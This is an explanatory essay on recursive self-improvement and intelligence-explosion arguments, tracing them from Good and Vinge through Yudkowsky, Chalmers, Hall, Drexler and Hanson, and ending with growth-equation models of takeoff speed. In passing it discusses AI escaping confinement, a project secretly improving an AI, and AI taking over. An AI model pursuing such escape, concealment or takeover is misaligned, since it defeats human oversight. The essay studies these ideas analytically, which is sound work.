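# Recursive self-improvement and the unpredictability of a human-equivalent general AI system

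## The claim and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued that this process would run away once AI became about as able as a person, and that nobody could foresee what would follow. They reason that a machine as clever as its builders could take over the building, and that its successors would get better at making successors until they were far cleverer than any human.

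Most of the terms used in this debate have settled meanings. A human-equivalent general AI is a system about as able as a capable human across most kinds of intellectual work, including AI research. A superintelligence is a system far more able than any human in almost all intellectual domains. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by when it starts, how fast it happens and how far it goes. An intelligence explosion is self-improvement that raises capability so fast that years of progress happen in months or less.

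"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) put them in a causal order, with recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the hypothetical end state. They also require that a system undergoing RSI improve its capacity to improve, so learning alone is not enough. A spam filter that retrains itself on each day's mail does not meet this requirement, because it gets better at catching spam without getting better at retraining.

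### The argument in premises

1. A system with human-level ability across domains can do AI research.
2. Its improvements compound until it far exceeds humans.
3. Nobody can tell in advance how fast or how far this will go.
4. A less capable mind cannot predict what a more capable one will do.
5. What happens to the world then depends on what that system does.

Therefore no one can foresee the outcome.

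The list mixes claims about machines with claims about human knowledge, and the two kinds need different evidence. Experiments and economic data can help to show whether AI systems can do AI research and whether the gains compound. Whether a weaker mind could ever predict a stronger one is closer to a philosophical question, and in places a mathematical one. A person can also accept one kind of claim and reject the other. One well-known school of thought holds that the gains compound but that the whole curve is predictable. Someone could also expect self-improvement to stop early and still think the resulting system, a little smarter than its makers, would be impossible to predict.

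The argument needs premise 5, though it is easy to overlook. A superhuman system that proved theorems in isolation, and whose results reached nobody, would not make the future any harder to predict, however baffling it was.

### What exactly is unpredictable

The word "unpredictable" here can apply to the course of the takeoff (when it starts, how fast it goes and how far), the system's actions (such as which designs it produces and which messages it sends), or the outcomes (the state of the world afterwards, including whether people are alive and who is in charge). Any of these may be unpredictable in practice, if more data, time or effort would make it predictable, or unpredictable in principle, if no amount of these would.

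A visit to the vet shows the difference between predicting an expert's actions and predicting the result. A woman who takes in her dog with an infected ear cannot say how many visits the cure will take, or which instrument the vet will pick up next and why. But she can be fairly confident that the ear will be healthy in a month, because she knows what the vet is trying to do and that the vet is good at it. With an old and very sick animal, she may know exactly which injection is coming but not whether it will work. Her ignorance is practical, since a few years of veterinary school would remove most of it. The dog cannot predict the vet either, and no amount of experience will teach it what an antibiotic is.

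This comparison shows a gap in the argument's last step. Even if nobody can predict what the system will do, and the fate of the world depends on what it does, it does not follow that nobody can predict the fate of the world. The dog's owner cannot predict what the vet will do, but she can predict the outcome well enough because she knows the vet's aims. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that people will not know a superintelligence's aims.

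The difference between unpredictability in practice and in principle matters just as much. Our ignorance of how fast a takeoff will run seems to be like the owner's, which measurement might reduce. People who say that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one usually mean something more like the dog's ignorance. Much of the writing on the subject inadvertently treats the first kind of ignorance as if it were as impossible to overcome as the second.

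### From Good to Yudkowsky

The argument descends from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper in the series *Advances in Computers* by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good wrote in a note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, that the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

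Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He thought there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

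Good's argument is simpler than the modern one because his machine is superhuman from the start. A machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, more or less by definition. A human-equivalent system can do AI research only about as well as people do, which on its face just adds more researchers of the existing kind. Getting from there to a system far more capable than people requires a separate argument.

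Good also did not claim that the future was unknowable. The paper opens with the hopeful forecast that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage at length, including the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Good is therefore a source for the ideas of AI research done by machines and compounding gains, but not for any claim about the limits of prediction.

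Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, came to the limits of prediction through his fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) was about the amplification of intelligence. In an introduction to the story, quoted on the page *Vinge law*, he recalled trying a straightforward extrapolation of technology and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought extrapolation breaks down for any writer who imagines a greater intelligence. Vinge wrote that a bright person like Mark Twain could predict television, but that a dog could never make that kind of extrapolation. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he dated his first use of "singularity" in this sense to a 1982 panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

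Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, gave the idea its standard form. Vinge argued that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Those beings would then drive progress much faster, and could create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. He compared this to evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while humans solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran such experiments even faster would surpass humans as humans surpassed the animals. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

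The essay's best-known image is "an opaque wall across the future", which Vinge said his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction had come to feel as they tried to work out what technology may actually do. They had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future. Even interplanetary empires seemed to belong on the far side of the wall. People now call the wall a prediction horizon, the point beyond which Vinge thought humans could foresee nothing useful. He did estimate when it would be reached, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

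The wall is modest evidence of unpredictability. A group of imaginative people found something hard to imagine, which might as easily reflect a lack of effort or data as a limit on human minds. Vinge himself kept guessing about what lay beyond the wall. He argued that competition would make any ban useless, that confinement would fail against a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it, and that human extinction was one possible result. He also expected superhuman minds to share and merge parts of themselves over very fast links, and said the best guesses would come from thinking about what he called strong superhumanity.

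Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. The distinction corresponds to two strengths of unpredictability. A person might fail to keep up with a merely faster mind but still follow its reasoning afterwards, given enough time. Only a mind that is better in kind would be as far beyond people's understanding as human insight is beyond a dog's, and Vinge's essay does not show that the first systems past human level would be better in kind.

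The barrier to prediction that Vinge described also does not depend on RSI. He listed four routes to the singularity: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any of these would prevent prediction, because the barrier comes from the presence of a greater mind, however it arose.

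Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), reintroduced self-improvement and added the claim that its speed is unknown. His central idea was the seed AI, a system designed from the outset to improve itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished a slow takeoff, in which AI takes months or years to pass beyond human level, from a hard takeoff, in which it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. He focused on the hard takeoff partly because he wanted to design for safety the way a cautious engineer plans a toll bridge, by assuming ten times the expected traffic, whereas a cautious accountant would assume half. He also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely scenario.

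A year later, Yudkowsky (2002) described the mechanism more fully in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is an example of weak self-improvement. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so the stock grows exponentially, but human brains stay roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the improver. Once a seed AI has rewritten one of its own components, it is partly the cause of that component, and any later gain in its general intelligence may let it rewrite the component again. At first this adds little, because the human programmers still do nearly all the work. Progress can continue without them if reaching one level of ability lets the AI find enough further improvements to reach the next.

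Yudkowsky also briefly defended the first premise. If humans can build a system up to human-equivalent intelligence, he wrote, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that the system could never master the programming problem its makers had already solved. He also thought it would be too great a coincidence for AI to stall at exactly the human level. The first argument is fairly persuasive that such a system could do the work, but it leaves open how much faster the work would then go.

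Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that. The exponential growth of human culture could not answer the question, because human intelligence stayed constant during that growth. If intelligence itself changed, progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later. This is the third premise of the argument in its original form. Yudkowsky was admitting ignorance about what would happen in practice, at a time when there was no self-improving AI to measure. The premise is also somewhat at odds with his judgment a year earlier that a very fast takeoff was the most likely one.

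### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas, and Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate them in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He found three schools of thought, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

| School | Advocates named | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive |
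| Event horizon | Vernor Vinge | Human brains have produced all progress so far, and smarter minds will make a future that differs in kind | To know what a superhuman mind would do you must be at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence is the source of technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the climb reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits |

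The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. The clearest conflict involves Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. On the event horizon view, this is impossible because the forecaster would have to outguess a mind greater than any human one. On the intelligence explosion view, the forecaster is using the wrong curve, since researchers who think at the speed of transistors will not keep to a pace set by human researchers. Kurzweil was therefore extrapolating into a future that Vinge called unknowable. A website of Kurzweil's writings nevertheless carried Vinge's essay, under the heading *What is the Singularity?*, with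 a note on Vinge's view that no current models suffice to predict beyond the event.

The five premises draw on two of the schools and contain the same conflict. They include a prediction that the improvements will compound until the system far exceeds humans, and much of this would happen after the system has overtaken the people making the prediction. By then, the system itself would choose whether to keep improving itself, stop, or turn to something else. If a less capable mind can predict nothing about the actions of a more capable one, nobody has grounds to say that the compounding will continue.

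Weakening the fourth premise would resolve the problem. One could say that people cannot predict a superior mind's particular moves but can predict broad tendencies, such as a tendency to become more capable. This would preserve the second premise, but some broad facts about the outcome might then be predictable too, so the conclusion that no one can foresee the outcome would no longer follow as stated.

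Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about people mashing the schools into "Singularity paste", and people still do it. On October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), the text of the speech published two days later, quotes Vinge's line about discarding our models. But Clark used "singularity" to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up, and he went on to forecast faster science and rapid change in the economy. This claim about acceleration could be entirely right even if there is no point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

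Since Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote, the loop has partly begun to operate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026) describe how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it further. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. According to Anthropic figures they cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI carries out by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. They judge an intelligence explosion possible, on evidence they call preliminary, and want policymakers to start preparing before one begins.

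## Whether human-level general ability is the threshold

The first premise, that a system with human-level ability across domains can do AI research, is close to true by definition, because AI research is one of the domains. For the argument to hold, human level must also be the point where self-improvement takes off. Whether it is depends on which human serves as the standard, which abilities count and how many copies of the system someone can run.

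### Which human, and which abilities

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, drew the lines more exactly than most. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, complained on the website of the think tank IEET that Chalmers had refused to define these terms in a talk. The paper does define them.)

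Most AI research happens between the first two lines. The average person can't do it, so a system that only equals the average person can't either. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall put the IQ needed to be a research scientist at about 140. He wondered whether a sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. Hall admitted that IQ tests only measure skills that go along with inventiveness, but the standard still has to be a capable researcher.

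Breadth is harder to define. Human abilities tend to occur together, so an employer who meets a good mathematician can assume that she can also read a memo and notice when a plan is silly. An AI system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that found better solutions than human experts did to a problem in AI safety research, and others that are sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

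A system might far exceed any human in mathematics but fall short in research judgement, so it could spend months proving theorems about the wrong problem. It would be human-equivalent if that means a good average across skills, but not if it means matching a capable human at every skill. If skills start at different levels and improve together, then by the time the weakest reaches human level, the others will be far above it. The first system to meet the stricter definition would therefore already be superhuman at most things, and much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine than "human-equivalent" suggests.

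Recursive self-improvement may begin before AI reaches human-level general ability. If it requires only skill at AI research, it could start with a system that is very bad at running a restaurant or settling a divorce. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. In 2007, Hall predicted the opposite, that early human-level systems would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. He was wrong about the order, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

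But AI research takes a broad range of skills, including choosing problems, interpreting ambiguous results, and deciding which expensive experiment to run next. As long as people have to do even one of these, the self-improvement loop can go no faster than they do at that step. The threshold is therefore something like general ability within AI research, which requires much more than coding but less than human equivalence. If so, the loop could start before anyone agrees that human-level AI exists.

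Zhang and colleagues propose a different threshold. They argue that a language model needs introspection, meaning the capacity to simulate its own workings and aim changes at them, before it can keep improving by itself. They draw an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's view that automata below a critical size could build only simpler automata, while those above it could build more complex ones. They point out that today's self-improvement loops mostly level off quickly, in one case after a few rounds.

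In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers had already addressed a version of this idea, the claim that nobody could design a superhuman system without complete knowledge of their own mind. He answered that artificial evolution and machine learning offer routes that don't require such knowledge. Engineers train today's models without understanding their own brains or most of what goes on inside the models, which supports his answer. A system that rewrites its own parts may need introspection, but one that builds successors the way people do could manage without it.

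### What copying does to parity

A trained AI system is a file, so a developer that has one at the level of a good researcher can run as many copies as its computers will hold, and can replace them all at once when it has a better version. A company cannot duplicate a human researcher, who needs more than twenty years of training and takes much of her knowledge with her when she leaves. Chan and colleagues point out that software gains can go back into research almost immediately, whereas better chips have to wait for years of manufacturing and construction.

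Chan and colleagues also estimate how many copies there could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. If a working day takes up to ten times more or fewer tokens, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

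The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. For a company with 4,000, the range is equivalent to 500 to 50,000 machine researchers per human.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems, though it could easily cost more. It also assumes that the company would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers. But even if the central figure were a thousand times too high, the company would still have 20,000 machine researchers, five times its human staff.

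It is much less certain what 20 million researchers could accomplish than how many the computers could run. Chan and colleagues say that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is good evidence that researchers matter at today's numbers, but weaker evidence about what the millionth would add. They also concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

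Speed adds to the effect of numbers. Hall calculated that if computing kept to Moore's law, the same human-level software would run a thousand times as fast ten years later on hardware of the same price. It could then take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall distinguished speed from ability, much as Vinge did with his fast-thinking dog, because a slower computer can eventually compute anything a faster one can.

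In practice, the distinction may not be very reassuring. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its methods were no better than theirs.

Faster computers could also speed up the research that makes computers faster. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs that run at computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers credits this "speed explosion" to a 1985 paper by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The laws of physics rule out an endless series of doublings. This calculation also leaves out chip factories, which do not work faster just because the designers think faster.

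### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Copying and speed multiply what a human-level system can do, but they don't make any single copy more intelligent. Chalmers argued in three steps that AI would go beyond human level: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also qualified each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to build further systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

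The second step requires people to reach human level by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, so this is probably the least doubtful of the three steps.

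For the third step Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction, and then restated it so that it did not require a single quantity called intelligence. Take any capacity G that comes in degrees, such as programming ability. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could build. Starting from humans, G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- Humans can build a system with more G than they have, so G′(humans) is greater than G(humans).
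- Whenever one system has more G than another, it is ahead by at least the same ratio in what it can build, so G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b).

Suppose the first machine is 10% better at programming than its makers. The second condition implies that the best machine it can build is at least 10% better than the best its makers could build, and so at least 10% better than itself. The same holds for every later machine. After n rounds, programming ability is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, so it passes a hundred times the human level by round 49.

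Chalmers called the second condition the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. This is thin evidence, because it is a single anecdote and Turing could draw on the work of many other mathematicians. The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If an ability grows by 10% a round, its logarithm grows by a fixed amount a round, which is a shrinking proportion of the total. Chalmers accepted this and restricted the thesis to measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

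A schoolteacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the reasoning with a parody. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so this superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. People have taught teachers for thousands of years without causing one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the pupils' brains would eventually limit the gains. AI designers may avoid the limit set by brains, because they can change the AI's equivalent of a brain. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't show that an intelligence explosion would happen. Good's argument also needs proportionality to hold for designing AI.

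Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the thesis. Thorstad later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that Chalmers's defence relies on scientifically implausible growth assumptions.

Even if programming ability exploded, other abilities might not. Chalmers listed some that people care about, including the ability to do science, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy. Each would explode only if it rose with a self-amplifying capacity, or at least if the capacity to build systems that have it did. He considered it an open question whether this would happen. The answer matters for the argument's fifth premise, because a machine superhuman only at writing software might not determine what happens to the world.

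### Building an equal is not enough

Human-level ability alone does not meet Chalmers's first condition. A system that can build only its own equal produces no gain in ability, however many times the process repeats. Hall had made the same point three years earlier. If humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could by assumption build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit.

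Hall called the level of ability at which a learning system could improve itself without limit, if such a level exists, "universality". There was plenty of evidence against the existence of such a level. Chimpanzees learn many things but will never build a chimp-level AI. Individual humans do not improve exponentially either. The programs AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the open-ended learning that AI researchers wanted, worked well for a while and then stalled.

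Hall still concluded that universality is possible, mainly because of science. An individual scientist has a limited memory, becomes less open to new ideas and dies, but the scientific community has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that imitates the whole community. Unlimited improvement therefore needs a whole community of systems at the level of research scientists, and Hall expected this to make takeoff slower than many people imagined. He added that humans could then in principle come to understand anything the machines discovered, given enough time, which, if true, is a problem for the argument's fourth premise.

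Hall's conclusion about speed has not held up well, because it assumed that hardware would be scarce. He believed that a human-level AI would occupy one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and that a community of such AIs was therefore a long way off. On Chan and colleagues' figures, a developer would have such a community almost as soon as it had its first human-level AI.

Part of Hall's argument still holds, however. He thought communities succeed partly because their members are wrong in different ways, so a maverick like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the consensus in his field, can turn out to be right. A million copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Unless developers can make the copies differ in useful ways, a million of them may be more like one extremely productive scientist than a scientific community.

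### Improvement without a self-improver

Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers mostly pictured a system that designs its successor or rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, and that AI technology improves faster as AI takes over more of them. This could lead to an intelligence explosion without any single system that modifies itself or has broad goals of its own.

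Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Some services would translate, some would design and others would develop new services. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could. He thought people could guide and monitor this process without slowing it down, because they would not have to take part in every step of the basic research. A strongly self-modifying agent would become easier to build but less worth building, since the world would already have superintelligent services.

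If Drexler is right, "when does a system become human-equivalent?" is the wrong question. The self-improvement loop could close across a whole company or industry while every component remained below human level in most respects, and nobody could say exactly when it happened. Work inside AI companies does look something like this. Research staff hand tasks to teams of AI systems, and the output goes into training the next generation. Drexler seems to have been right about how improvement would happen, but these systems are mostly copies of a few general-purpose models rather than the specialised services he had in mind.

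### Hanson against a local takeoff

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also expected society to move much of its intelligence into machines. He doubted that one small project could use self-improvement to outrun everyone else. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchange. ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.)

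Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. Few investors would believe the business plan. Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools, came closest to carrying it out. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson thought that a few more big insights would not have saved the project, because useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

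Hanson found the same pattern in the largest changes in history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster, but neither let its first users take everything. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it did not take over the world, because other places could copy it and it needed to trade with them. He also distrusted growth models in which two things speed each other up, because such models leave out dozens of other factors that usually keep growth steady.

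Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked the essential ingredient, output that quickly becomes part of the thing producing it. Better software did not give Engelbart's team better brains. Yudkowsky thought the right precedent was the arrival of human intelligence, and Hanson agreed that one kind of creature had displaced its rivals then. Yudkowsky also argued that AI projects resembled separate species more than trading partners, because they mostly rewrote their own code and borrowed little of what other projects' systems had learned.

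Yudkowsky placed the critical point at or, more probably, well before the level of a slightly superhuman mind that could write its own textbooks on AI theory. He expected a rapid rise after that. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky considered this range narrow compared with all the speeds a machine process might have, so he thought any takeoff would probably look fast to humans. His argument did not require takeoff to happen within a week, and two years would be fast enough. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years.

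Yudkowsky and Hanson couldn't agree on how hard the improvements would be to find. Yudkowsky pointed to flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend on red herrings and silly ideas, and estimated that removing them would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His answer is fair, because the flaws are good evidence that minds better than ours are possible but very little evidence about how long it would take to design one.

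Yudkowsky was more persuasive about Engelbart, whose tools only helped people invent things. His comparison with species has held up poorly, however. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months, so a great deal does leak, as Hanson expected. That lag may not stay harmless, though. If the leading company's research became ten times faster, the company would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in more than three years.

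## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how hard the improvements would be to find, which bears on the second premise, that a system's improvements compound until it far exceeds humans. Better AI can do better research, which in turn makes better AI, but this feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself", as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Progress can keep speeding up, hold a steady pace or fade.

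Yudkowsky later named the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its present intelligence to improve itself. He compared it to an atomic pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers slightly fewer than one further fission on average, and keeps growing if it triggers slightly more than one. His main evidence that the returns do not fall steeply was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and the extra tissue apparently kept giving them a net reproductive advantage. This evidence is about how evolution could improve brains, and it has little bearing on how quickly software researchers run out of good ideas.

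### The growth equation

The simplest mathematical model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, and k is a constant. The feedback exponent, p, determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so it grows by the same percentage every year, like money at compound interest. If p is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and the percentage falls over time. If p is above 1, the percentage rises.

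It follows from the equation that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Here is what happens to a system whose first doubling takes a year:

| p | Kind of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 10 years |
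| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.5 times | Just under 2 years |

The last two rows show singular growth, in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time, here 3.4 years and 2 years respectively. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He suggests treating the singularity as physicists often do, as a sign of where the model must break down. A hyperbola could still describe most of the growth better than an exponential does.

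Strictly speaking, Premise 2 can be true even if p is not above 1. At p = 0.5, a system still becomes a thousand times as capable, but this takes a human lifetime, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

The equation describes RSI only if A stands for something that helps with AI research. Even then, gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next, as Liu, Feng and colleagues point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents.

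### Deriving the exponent from the economics of ideas

Economists who study innovation already had an equation for how research turns into progress. The version that most writers on RSI use comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones thought technology had grown exponentially because the population had grown exponentially.

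AI changes the equation by changing where researchers come from. Suppose AI does all the research and A measures efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. The research workforce is then L = CA, where C is the computing power. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the simple growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, which means that the researchers each improvement adds must speed up research by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

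Human population growth may be an earlier example of a similar process. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which led to better technology that could feed more people. Kremer's equations gave hyperbolic growth. The pattern broke in the twentieth century, when richer families chose to have fewer children, so it is a good example of a model that predicts a singularity but fails long before reaching it.

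The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here. Chan and colleagues, like most of the economists, use it for λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r in the economists' sense, p = 1 + β(r − 1), so p is above 1 exactly when r is, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, returns to research are 2 and the exponent is 1.3. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, returns to research are 3 but the exponent is only 1.2, so the field with the higher returns accelerates more slowly. Someone who mistook that 3 for the exponent would expect each doubling to take a quarter as long as the last, when it would actually take 87% as long.

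The automated researchers in the derivation become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises this feature of the derivation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

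### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular, though not in the power-law equation. Suppose that dA/dt = A log A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes slightly more as their number grows, because they learn a little from one another. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. The test for a singularity in any such equation is to add up the time each small gain takes as capability rises to infinity. If the total is finite, growth is singular. Ord concedes that few equations fall between exponential and singular growth, and that a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push A log A out of that range.

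The zone becomes much wider once the model allows for improvement coming in rounds. Ord illustrates this with a microphone thirty metres from its speaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone again. In AI development, a step may take months, because a company has to train a new model before that model can help build the next one.

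A singularity is impossible if every round of self-improvement takes the same amount of time. Suppose each round adds A² to A, which is the discrete counterpart of p = 2. A system starting at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. A grows more than three-millionfold in five rounds, but it remains finite after any finite number of rounds. If a round takes three months, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so A never becomes infinite.

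Growth can be singular only if the rounds themselves get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains from the rounds add up to infinity, so that capability has no upper limit.

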